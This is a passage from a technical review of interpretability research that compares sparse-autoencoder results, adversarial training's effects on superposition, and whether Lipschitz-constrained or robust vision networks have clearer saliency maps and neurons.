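| Synthetic, high overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
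| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The elastic net usually left fewer latents dead, but it explained less of the variance on the language models, and far less on Llama. The comparison probably overstates its advantage in dead latents, because the TopK SAEs were trained without the extra loss term that researchers normally add to revive them. Chaudhry and colleagues didn't test whether people found the resulting latents easier to interpret.

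If their account is right, a smoothness constraint on the network can change how many latents die. A constraint that moves feature directions apart should make the ideal code more stable and keep more latents alive. Shrinking every feature equally leaves the angles between them, and therefore the gain, unchanged. A constraint that groups related features, as weight decay did in the Wikipedia experiment, could make the code less stable.

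### How stable SAE readings are

Small changes to a text can switch many latents on or off. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, edited short texts one token at a time and measured how many of the most active latents stayed among the most active, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. When they replaced a word with a synonym, 66–73% did, but the share fell to roughly 20–30% when they chose the edit to cause as much disruption as possible.

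Most of this turnover was probably among weaker latents, because none of the individually tracked latents, which included the most active ones, switched on or off after a synonym replacement. Edits aimed at a particular latent could still usually switch it off.

Li and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to the SAEs. Simple classifiers trained on the models' own activations still recognised a text's broad topic or sentiment after the edits, missing at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. But a broad topic could remain detectable even if the activations changed a lot. Separating the network's contribution from the SAE's would require measuring how far both the activations and the latents moved. The gain from input to latents is at most the network's gain times the encoder's, so a smoother network could give more stable latents even with an equally sensitive SAE.

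Smoothing the SAE is another option. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. It also fixed the decoder columns at length 1, so in effect the penalty shrank only the encoder. This limits the encoder's gain, although the paper didn't measure the gain.

With the penalty, the share of live latents that reappeared in SAEs trained from other random seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number that reappeared rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

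They also tested *steering*, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards the corresponding concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% with the ordinary SAE to 13.0% with the penalised one. However, they steered only with latents for which a language model had produced a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE qualified, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could be chance.

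Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly just reduces the size of the dictionary. An ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents might do as well, but they didn't train one for comparison. Either way, a small change to the SAE removed about 90% of its live latents while the language model was unchanged, so the number of live latents is a poor measure of how many features a network has.

### What a valid measure of polysemanticity must do

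Cleaner latents can also come at the expense of sparsity or accuracy. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study three properties of an SAE: its *rate*, which is L0; its *distortion*, which is the reconstruction error; and its polysemanticity. They define the last as

$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(1-\max_\ell \cos^2(\hat v_i,v_\ell)\Bigr),$$

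where $m$ is the number of latents, $\hat v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and the $v_\ell$ are the directions of the true concepts. A latent that matches one concept exactly contributes 0 to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes ½.

They prove that requiring a lower $P$ can never improve the best achievable error at a given L0, or the best achievable L0 at a given error. This is because a stricter limit on polysemanticity leaves only a subset of the original SAEs to choose from, and the best SAE in a subset can't be better than the best in the full set.

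How much monosemanticity raises an SAE's error depends on which concepts occur together. Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three concepts, "December", "Christmas" and "dice". With one latent for "December" and one for "dice", it misses every mention of "Christmas". Its "December" latent could instead represent both "December" and "Christmas", and be active only when they occur together. In Mencattini and colleagues' simplified model, where concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, this lowers the error if "December" occurs more often with "Christmas" than without it. The SAE with the lowest error is then polysemantic, even if the network stores the three concepts in perpendicular directions. So polysemantic latents aren't necessarily evidence of superposition in the network.

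The theorem also gives a test for proposed measures of polysemanticity. If one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, it meets a stricter limit on both, so it should tend to be more polysemantic. Mencattini and colleagues calculate how often a measure ranks such a pair the wrong way round. The rate would be zero for a perfect measure and one half for a random one.

They applied this test to nine measures from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, using SAEs trained on Gemma. One measure, automated interpretability, has a language model describe a latent and then scores how well the description predicts when the latent is active. It ranked 89% of pairs in the wrong order for TopK SAEs. Sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, had the lowest error rate for TopK SAEs, at 35%, but its error rate for ReLU SAEs was 71%. Only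 a measure of feature splitting had an error rate below 50% for both types, at 44% and 41%.

Automated interpretability may still be useful despite these results, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each L0 and error, and trained SAEs may fall well short of it. A badly trained SAE can be worse than another in all three respects, in which case a valid measure would rank the pair in the order that the test counts as wrong. Mencattini and colleagues also describe the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a measure could pass the test without tracking polysemanticity.

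If an SAE on the smooth network has cleaner latents but a higher error than one on the ordinary network, the difference may come only from the SAEs being at different points on the tradeoff. It is safer to train SAEs at several values of L0 on each network and compare the whole tradeoff curves.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The constrained and ordinary networks should have the same loss on the same data. If the constrained network can't reach the ordinary network's loss, researchers could compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary network that has the same loss as the constrained one.

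They should also standardise the activations before training the SAEs. A safe way is to subtract the mean and divide everything in a layer by one number, chosen so that the average squared length is the same in both networks. This preserves the angles between features and removes the effect of scale on λ. Chaudhry and colleagues scale each token's activation vector to length 1, which discards any information in its length. Equalising the variance in every direction would remove differences in spectrum, but it would also distort the quantity being measured. For example, two equally variable, independent features 60 degrees apart would end up at right angles. It seems better to leave the spectrum alone and report it alongside the results.

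Both the networks and the SAEs need to be trained with several random seeds. At an L0 of about 32 on Pythia-70M, the elastic net explained 69.6% to 75.9% of the variance across three seeds. That range is wider than the 4.1-point gap between its average and TopK's, so comparing a single run of each could have been misleading.

Finally, a comparison needs more than one measure, including some that test what happens when researchers intervene on latents. Gupte and colleagues removed the smallest half of Gemma 2 2B's weights and reused the SAEs trained on the original model. In the middle layers, a score for how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.96. But a score for whether deleting chosen latents removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, fell from 0.30 to 0.13. A score for whether deleting one concept's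 latents leaves other concepts intact fell from 0.042 to 0.009.

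## What adversarial training does to superposition

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes to its data. Researchers have measured its effect on superposition in toy models, image classifiers and a language model, with conflicting results. Toy models represented fewer features after adversarial training, while the number of effective features doubled in some image classifiers.

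### How small interferences add up

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the toy model's reading of feature $i$ by making a small change $\delta$ to the input. The reading changes by

$$w_i\cdot W\delta=\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)\,\delta_j.$$

If $\delta$ can have a length of at most ε, the attacker does best by changing every feature in proportion to its overlap with feature $i$. When the columns have length 1, the reading then shifts by

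$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{C_i}},$$

where $C_i$ is the feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. For a feature with its own dimension, the shift is only ε.

When 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each has a capacity of 0.2 and a typical overlap of 0.2 with each of the others. With an ε of 0.1, the attacker changes the target feature by 0.045 and each of the other 99 by about 0.009. Each of those 99 changes shifts the reading by only 0.0018, but together they shift it by 0.18, and the target's own change brings the total to 0.22. If their signs were random, the 99 contributions would mostly cancel and typically come to about 0.02. A network can therefore tolerate interference on ordinary inputs and still be easy to attack.

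The factor $1/\sqrt{C_i}$ is also the local gain from the input to that output when the ReLU is active, so lowering the gain near the data works directly against superposition in the toy model. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can repeat the trick at every layer of a deep network, because the spurious activations in one layer perturb the next.

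Elhage and colleagues reported the first evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability in 2022. They attacked toy models by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length, and vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks of 80% of the input's length.

### Why adversarial training proves no bound

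For a small ε, the worst loss an attacker can cause near an input $x$ is roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training on the worst perturbation is therefore close to adding a penalty on the length of that gradient. This lowers the gain at the training inputs, in directions that raise the loss. It doesn't limit the gain in other directions or far from the data.

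Even near the data, the result depends on the attack. A failed attack shows only that one method found nothing worse, so it doesn't put an upper limit on the damage as a Lipschitz bound does. ReLUs make this problem more serious because an inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore ignores the features feeding into it, even if a slightly larger change would switch it on. To reduce this problem, Gorton and Lewis add a little noise to the input before computing their one-step attack.

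### Whether superposition causes adversarial examples

In an older explanation of adversarial examples, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the correct class but that a tiny change to the image can erase or reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses these as well as *robust features*, such as an animal's overall shape, which survive such changes.

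For their best-known evidence, they altered images so that a network put them in the wrong class, then labelled the images with that class. A new network trained on these images still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained something useful. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contained small amounts of many useful features that interfere with the target. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

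The two explanations differ in what a network must do to become robust. If a feature is fragile because it is faint in the data, the network has to stop relying on it, but if the cause is overlap with other features' directions, the network could keep the feature and change its direction.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran the most controlled test of the superposition account. Each input in their synthetic task contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They can therefore recompute the right answer after an attack and count only genuine mistakes. A linear network squeezes the input into $m$ dimensions and then scores the classes. The best way to push it from class $j$ to class $k$ is a perturbation proportional to

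$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and the $w$'s are the directions along which the network reads the classes. When classes overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for classes that have nothing to do with $j$ or $k$.

Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The formula gives the direction that changes the score difference fastest in any linear network, so a competent attack should find it with or without superposition, which weakens the match as evidence. Stronger evidence came from a network with as many dimensions as classes. Its class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

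The evidence from real images is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before classification. When that layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. At 10 dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. But Shi and colleagues note that robustness stayed low and roughly flat across these widths. If overlap in the last layer were the main weakness, widening the layer should have helped. Superposition in earlier layers might still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, and leave open whether it is necessary.

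When they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in transformers without the narrow layer, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance before the final classification fell from 29 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stronger weight decay seems to have pushed the classes into fewer dimensions and made attacks exploit the overlap between them more, which is a reason to be cautious about smoothness constraints that shrink weights.

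### Toy models become less crowded

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 copies of the toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, measured by $\|W\|_F^2$ per dimension, and to greater vulnerability. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

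Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the features settled into opposed pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but one plausible reason is that when the bias is zero or negative, only one output of an opposed pair can be active at a time, so an attacker who raises one can't also raise the other.

They then trained new copies on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks of 10% of the input's length. At a given feature rarity, the adversarially trained models had less superposition and were less vulnerable to attack. In the pair they examined most closely, average interference between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained model.

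Halving the average doesn't show that the features moved apart, because interference here means the inner products $w_i\cdot w_j$, which depend on the columns' lengths as well as the angles between them. Dropping 29% of the features would halve the average over all pairs, and so would shrinking every column by 29%. Neither changes the angles between the remaining features. Gorton and Lewis also found that robust and ordinary models trained on the same data had strikingly similar arrangements of features, which suggests that rearrangement was not the main change.

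The robust models were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others. Another possible reason is that the biases are more negative, which can suppress weak readings and lower the local gain without changing $W$.

### Which features a robust toy model drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same toy model to examine which features adversarial training removes. When all 100 features had the same distribution, adversarially trained models dropped more of them than ordinary models did. Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, with the 70 weak features standing in for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary model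 dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels, where each feature was present 12% or 10% of the time.

The perfect match results partly from the experiment's settings. At a sparsity of 0.9, a feature is present 10% of the time, and its value before scaling is between 0.9 and 1. After scaling, a weak feature has a strength of about 0.19 and a strong one about 5.7. About three strong features are present at once, so the average input has a length of a little over 9. The attacker may change the input by 10% of that length, or just over 0.9, which is almost five times the strength of a weak feature. That is enough to fake about two dozen absent weak features at once, but it changes a strong feature by at most about 16%.

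By a rough calculation, ignoring all 70 weak features adds only about 0.25 to the average squared error. If the model stores all 100 features at full length and spreads them evenly, an attacker can cause a squared error of about 4.4 in a single strong feature's reading, compared with about 1.3 if the model stores only the 30 strong features. Almost any training method that gives substantial weight to error under attack should therefore drop the weak features.

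The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that are weak compared with the attack. It doesn't show whether the non-robust features of real images are weak in this sense, or what happens to a strong feature that is vulnerable only because of its direction.

The experiment with identical features is more informative in one respect. No feature was initially more fragile than another, so the robust model must have dropped more of them because they competed for space. But Elimadi chose the sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, because the robust model consistently dropped more features in that range. At sparsity levels of 0.98 and above, both kinds of model represented all 100 features.

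Elimadi also reports that the features the robust model kept had a total interference close to −1, as features in opposed pairs do. This fits the low vulnerability of opposed pairs. Elimadi reports more harmful interference for the dropped features, but this means little because the comparison used rescaled columns. A dropped feature's column is less than 0.01 long, so its direction may be mostly left over from training.

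### Robust networks are easier for SAEs to reconstruct

For real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis used SAE error as a stand-in for superposition. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the four main stages of ResNet18 networks, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist changes of length 0, 1, 3 or 5. With 8, 16 or 32 active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations first, so a difference in overall scale can't explain this. It's unclear why the paper gives the stages' widths as 256 to 2,048, since a standard ResNet18 has widths of 64 to 512.

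They also ran attacked images through the SAEs. In the last stage, a strong multi-step attack raised the number of active latents from 126 to 351. They think this suggests that attacks work by activating many interfering features. The increase may also come from giving an SAE unfamiliar activations, so random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

A language model showed the same pattern. Elimadi (2026) continued training copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a billion tokens in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. One copy trained normally. In the main robust copy, half of the training loss came from text whose token embeddings an attacker had shifted by up to 10% of their average length. After training, this kind of attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the robust copy and 1.64 in the normal copy.

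At the same L0, the SAE's squared error was 2.65% lower on the robust copy, and 12% lower after normalising the activations. The raw difference was small but consistent across three SAE seeds. The robust copy also used fewer latents on a task that involves choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. At the relevant words, 1,196 different latents were active at least once, compared with 1,612 in the normal copy.

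Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what could lower SAE error apart from less superposition. But SAE error also falls when a few directions account for more of the variance. Elimadi's data suggest that this happened in GPT-2, since variance fell off more steeply from the largest direction to the smallest in more robust copies of the model. Elimadi treats this as independent support for the SAE result because the measurement doesn't involve an SAE, but the steeper falloff could just as well have caused that result.

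### Some classifiers gain features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. The paper trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes, network width and attack strength. It counted each network's *effective features*, a number that depends on how evenly activity is spread over an SAE's latents.

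With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, especially in early layers. With three, the number often rose under weak attacks and fell under strong ones. The paper calls the cases with an increase the *abundance regime*, in which the network has room to add features that help its defence, and those with a decrease the *scarcity regime*, in which it relies on fewer features.

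The regressions estimate how the relative change in effective features, per unit of attack strength, depends on the task and the network:

- **Task difficulty.** The change fell by 0.745 for each step from two to three, five and ten classes. Going from two classes to ten at an attack strength of 0.3 therefore lowers the final count by about 67% of its starting value.
- **Width of small networks.** The change rose by 0.220 for each unit of the logarithm of width. If this is the natural logarithm, widening a network from 8 to 512 neurons raises the final count by about 27% of its starting value at the same attack strength.
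- **Width of ResNet-18.** The change rose by 31.0 for each unit of the natural logarithm of width, based on four widths.

The ResNet figure isn't comparable with the others. At double width, the estimated change was close to 80 per unit of attack strength, which would mean a 25-fold increase at a strength of 0.3. But no layer grew more than about fourfold, so the CIFAR-10 attacks were presumably much weaker.

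ResNet-18 also showed both effects. The early layers lost up to half of their effective features, the middle layers changed little, and the number in the late layers grew by up to four times. At a quarter of the normal width, the late layers no longer gained features and the early layers lost fewer. The paper speculates that early layers process fine detail, which attackers can easily exploit, while late layers can safely elaborate on more meaningful features. Some results fit the overall account badly. For example, fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

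### Can the results be reconciled?

The studies differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Network | Task | Measure | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy model | Reconstruct 100 equal features | $\Vert W\Vert_F^2$ per dimension | Lower |
| Elimadi | Toy model | Reconstruct 30 strong and 70 weak features | Number of columns at least 0.01 long | All 70 weak features dropped |
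| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet18 | 1,000 classes | SAE error at fixed L0 | Lower |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 Small | Predict text | SAE error at fixed L0 | 2.65% lower |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | Small classifiers | 2 classes | Effective features | Up to twice as many |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | Small classifiers | 10 classes | Effective features | Up to 60% fewer |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | ResNet-18 | 10 classes | Effective features | Fewer in early layers, more in late ones |

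Task difficulty relative to capacity would explain most of the table. The toy models have five times as many features as dimensions, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and GPT-2 has to choose among about 50,000 tokens using 768 dimensions, so all of these should count as scarcity. The toy models also had little chance of showing an increase, because their task gives them a fixed list of features to reconstruct, while a classifier can use any features that help it separate the classes, including new ones.

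The sparsest toy models fit this explanation too, because rare features seldom interfere. At a sparsity of 0.98, adversarial training removed no features. Extending the toy result to language models is therefore risky, because their features can be even sparser. In Elimadi's GPT-2 SAEs, the average latent is active on about 0.26% of tokens, a sparsity of 0.997. However, GPT-2 probably has many more features per dimension than the toy model.

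The choice of measure could also produce the disagreement. Suppose one layer has 10 equally strong, perpendicular features, with four active on each input, and another has 20, with two active on each input. An SAE limited to two active latents per input reconstructs the second layer perfectly but captures only half of the first layer's activity. The second layer therefore looks simpler by SAE error, even though it has twice as many effective features. A robust ResNet could likewise use more features overall but fewer on each input, in which case both ResNet results would be right.

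Differences in the scale of the activations are a more worrying possible explanation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* used the same sparsity penalty for every network, and its list of SAE settings includes no standardisation of the activations. If they were not standardised, smaller activations alone would lower the count, as in the earlier example with four features. Adversarial training could then produce much of the reported pattern if it shrinks activations on hard tasks and enlarges them on easy ones. Network width might also affect the size of the activations.

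The paper estimated the slopes by pooling measurements on clean images and on images attacked at the strength used in training. Networks trained against stronger attacks were therefore also tested on more heavily altered images, which may activate more latents even in an unchanged network. The paper also plots the clean and attacked results separately, and the gap between them ranged from negligible to substantial.

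The capacity explanation seems more likely than a pure artefact, because it predicts the direction of the effect across tasks and widths measured the same way. But its support comes mostly from one paper with one measure. A good test would be to train SAEs on standardised activations from the two-class and ten-class networks and compare SAE error and effective features on the same clean images.

### Fewer features or better-separated ones

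A network can lower the total interference between its features by representing fewer of them or by moving them apart. Moving them apart makes the same computation easier to interpret, but dropping features changes the computation.

Dropping features usually helps to separate the rest. When 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each one's squared overlaps with the others add up to 4. With only 30 features, they add up to 0.5. The remaining features overlap much less, but they are still in superposition because they outnumber the dimensions.

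Telling the two effects apart would require matching features across the ordinary and robust networks and comparing the angles between the shared ones. None of these studies did this in a real network. In the toy models, the arrangements of features were similar before and after, which suggests that dropping or shrinking features matters more. When a network in the abundance regime gains effective features, any improvement in clarity can't come from having fewer of them. If people find its features easier to recognise, that may be because better features replaced obscure ones.

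Losing features can make a network easier to interpret, depending partly on which ones are lost. Non-robust features are often too faint for people to notice, so they would be hard to name even if an SAE found them. A network without them has fewer features to explain, and more of those that remain may make sense to humans. But faint features can be important. A hairline fracture changes very little of an X-ray and may be the only thing that matters in it. Adversarial training also doesn't help someone who needs to understand an ordinary network already in use, because that network still relies on the features its robust counterpart lost.

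In the GPT-2 experiment, simplification is hard to separate from lost ability. On a task that requires predicting a year later than a given one, the robust copy used 36% fewer latents, but its score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, where 0 means no useful signal. Across the seven copies, scores fell as robustness rose. The robust copy may therefore use fewer latents partly because it lost some of its skill at the task.

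The task with two names is better evidence of simplification, because the robust copy used 26% fewer latents with nearly the same accuracy (99.4%, compared with 99.6%). But accuracy measures only whether the model prefers the right name, and when it is this close to the maximum, it could hide a change in how strong that preference is.

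## Whether smoother vision networks have clearer neurons and saliency maps

The idea that smoother vision networks are easier to understand is older than SAEs. Most of the tests date from 2017 to 2023 and examined which images activate single neurons and *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel of an image affects the network's output. The clearest improvement was in saliency maps, and the evidence that neurons become clearer is much weaker.

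### Why optimal transport gives meaningful gradients

A saliency map is the absolute value of the output's gradient at each pixel. In ordinary classifiers, these maps often look like scattered noise. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, 2022) obtained much cleaner maps by training 1-Lipschitz networks with an unusual loss.

The loss comes from *optimal transport*, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as short a distance as possible overall. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, a *transport plan* pairs cat images with dog images so that partners are close together on average. If $f$ is the network's score, positive for cats and negative for dogs, the loss is

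$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dogs}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{cats}}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;m-y\,f(x))\bigr],$$

where $y$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The first two terms push the average scores of cats and dogs as far apart as the Lipschitz constraint allows. The last term penalises images that are on the wrong side of zero or within a margin $m$ of it.

For example, suppose images have only two pixels and the plan pairs a cat at (3, 4) with a dog at (0, 0). They are 5 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function can give them scores that differ by at most 5. At the optimum the scores differ by exactly 5, so the score falls at the maximum rate of 1 along the whole line from cat to dog. Since the gradient can't be longer than 1, it must lie along that line and equal (0.6, 0.8).

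The same gradient leads to the nearest adversarial example. If the cat's score is 2.5, moving a distance of 2.5 against the gradient reaches (1.5, 2), where the score is zero. No closer point can have a score of zero, because a 1-Lipschitz score can't fall by 2.5 over a shorter distance. An attack on such a network therefore moves a cat towards its partner among the dogs. Serrurier and colleagues followed the gradient on handwritten digits and turned a 0 into a recognisable 5.

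Their proofs assume two classes and a perfectly optimised $f$. The result about adversarial examples also requires that the classes don't overlap and the margin is small enough. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used a modified loss and found the changes along the gradient less clear.

The Lipschitz constraint alone can't explain the cleaner maps. Dividing an ordinary network's output by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, but this scales all its saliency values equally and leaves their pattern unchanged. The loss matters because it favors networks whose output changes as steeply as the constraint allows in the direction that separates the classes.

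### What the saliency maps scored

Serrurier and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones that had the same number of layers and neurons. *Fidelity* is the correlation between the importance a saliency map gives to a set of pixels and the drop in the network's score when noise replaces those pixels. *Instability* is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images, so lower is better.

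| Dataset | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, ordinary | Instability, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| CelebA (moustache or not) | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better on every dataset, though the gain in fidelity on cats and dogs was tiny. Even the best fidelity was low, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

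Low curvature probably improves both measures, because a gradient predicts the effect of replacing whole groups of pixels only if it stays roughly the same over large changes. Low gain alone can't improve them, because both are correlations, and multiplying a network's output by a constant doesn't change a correlation.

Serrurier and colleagues also compared the maps with human judgments, using the ClickMe dataset, which records the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images that people consider important. Their 1-Lipschitz ResNet50 was not trained on this data, but its maps matched the human judgments more closely than the maps of over 100 other networks, including a ResNet50 whose training explicitly rewarded such a match. However, a map can look sensible to people without reflecting how the network reached its decision.

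The networks also differed in more than smoothness. The ordinary ones used ReLUs and batch normalization, while the 1-Lipschitz ones used GroupSort. On ImageNet, the 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy was 67%, against 75% for the ordinary one, and doubling its parameters raised this only to 70%. On CelebA, the 1-Lipschitz network detected 86% of moustaches, against 47% for the ordinary one, but its false positive rate was 24%, against 1%, so the maps in that comparison explain quite different decisions.

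### Why a clean saliency map can hide mixed neurons

A saliency map shows the gradient of the output with respect to the input. By the chain rule, that gradient is the product of all the layers' Jacobians, and very different sets of hidden layers can give the same product.

Take a 1-Lipschitz network with two inputs, $x_1$ for a dog's snout and $x_2$ for a wheel. The two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

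GroupSort then sorts the two values by size, and the output is their sum divided by $\sqrt2$. Sorting doesn't change the sum, so the output is always $x_1$. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) everywhere, and the saliency map highlights only the snout. But both neurons respond to snouts and wheels. Every layer in this network is 1-Lipschitz, so even a strict limit on each layer does not separate the two features.

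A very simple mechanism can also produce a noisy saliency map. For example, a network might detect a faint, fine-grained fur texture with a single neuron that responds to nothing else, and the saliency map would look like speckle. Elimadi makes the related point that older research on robust networks examined sensitivity to inputs or the geometry of representations, not the size of the mechanism behind a behaviour.

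### Neurons that match labelled concepts

Training a network's output to be smooth does not necessarily make its hidden layers smooth. In the first version of *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), Dong, Su and colleagues gave this as a reason to constrain a hidden layer directly. They had found a neuron in the image classifier VGG-16 that seemed to detect bird heads. When images were altered to fool the network, the neuron responded to various objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not to real birds that the network misclassified as something else.

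Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons don't truly detect objects. But an attack succeeds by making the network compute "bird", so we would expect a neuron that contributes to that answer to activate. This shows that an attack can easily activate the neuron, but not that the neuron responds to several unrelated things in ordinary images.

Their remedy was adversarial training with an extra term that penalises the distance between the last convolutional layer's activations on an ordinary image and on its attacked version. The constraint therefore acts on internal activations near the data. In a shorter version of the paper, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) measured how many neurons matched concepts in Broden, a dataset of human-labelled colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects. The table shows the percentage of neurons that matched. The totals are calculated on the assumption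 that each neuron counts only towards its best match.

| Network | Textures, clean images | Parts and objects, clean images | All concepts, clean images | All concepts, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 13.3 | 23.8 | 38.7 | 28.6 |
| AlexNet, robust | 20.7 | 20.7 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| VGG-16 | 11.9 | 44.8 | 62.4 | 13.0 |
| VGG-16, robust | 18.0 | 39.5 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.7 | 38.1 | 57.5 | 12.2 |
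| ResNet-18, robust | 21.3 | 40.6 | 69.8 | 26.7 |

Robust training helped most on attacked images, where two of the three ordinary networks lost most of their matches. On clean images, most of the increase came from textures. Matches with parts and objects fell in AlexNet and VGG-16 and rose slightly in ResNet-18.

A second measure is closer to monosemanticity. It is high if the images that activate a neuron come from one class or a few closely related ones. A neuron that responded only to parrots would score 1, and one that responded equally to parrots and trucks would score about 0.5. On clean images, which interpreters normally study, robust training didn't improve the average score, which went from 0.0261 to 0.0251 in ResNet-18 and changed just as little in the other two networks. On attacked images it rose from 0.0133 to 0.0206, so the neurons became more consistent under attack.

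The robust networks were also 5.6 to 12.3 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues didn't report results without the extra term, so it is unclear how much adversarial training alone would have done.

### Clearer pictures of what neurons respond to

Another way to study a neuron is *feature visualisation*, which starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation. In ordinary networks, this tends to produce adversarial patterns that people can't interpret, unless researchers use tricks such as shifting and rotating the image between steps.

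Visualising robust networks takes less of this help. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reported that one can visualise and manipulate these networks' features directly. They also found the representations approximately invertible, so one can recover an image close to the original from its activations. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extended this inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It recovered several images from the same activations by starting from different random noise. Some were mirror images of the original, but they kept its content.

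A better picture of what most activates a neuron still leaves most of its behaviour unknown. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves that, in general, one can't reconstruct a function from the inputs that maximise and minimise it, even knowing its Lipschitz constant. But if a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and its Lipschitz constant is $K$, its activation at a distance $r$ from the image that maximises it is at least $1-Kr$. Beyond a distance of $1/K$, this bound gives no information, and the neuron could respond just as strongly to something unrelated.

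### Human tests of single neurons

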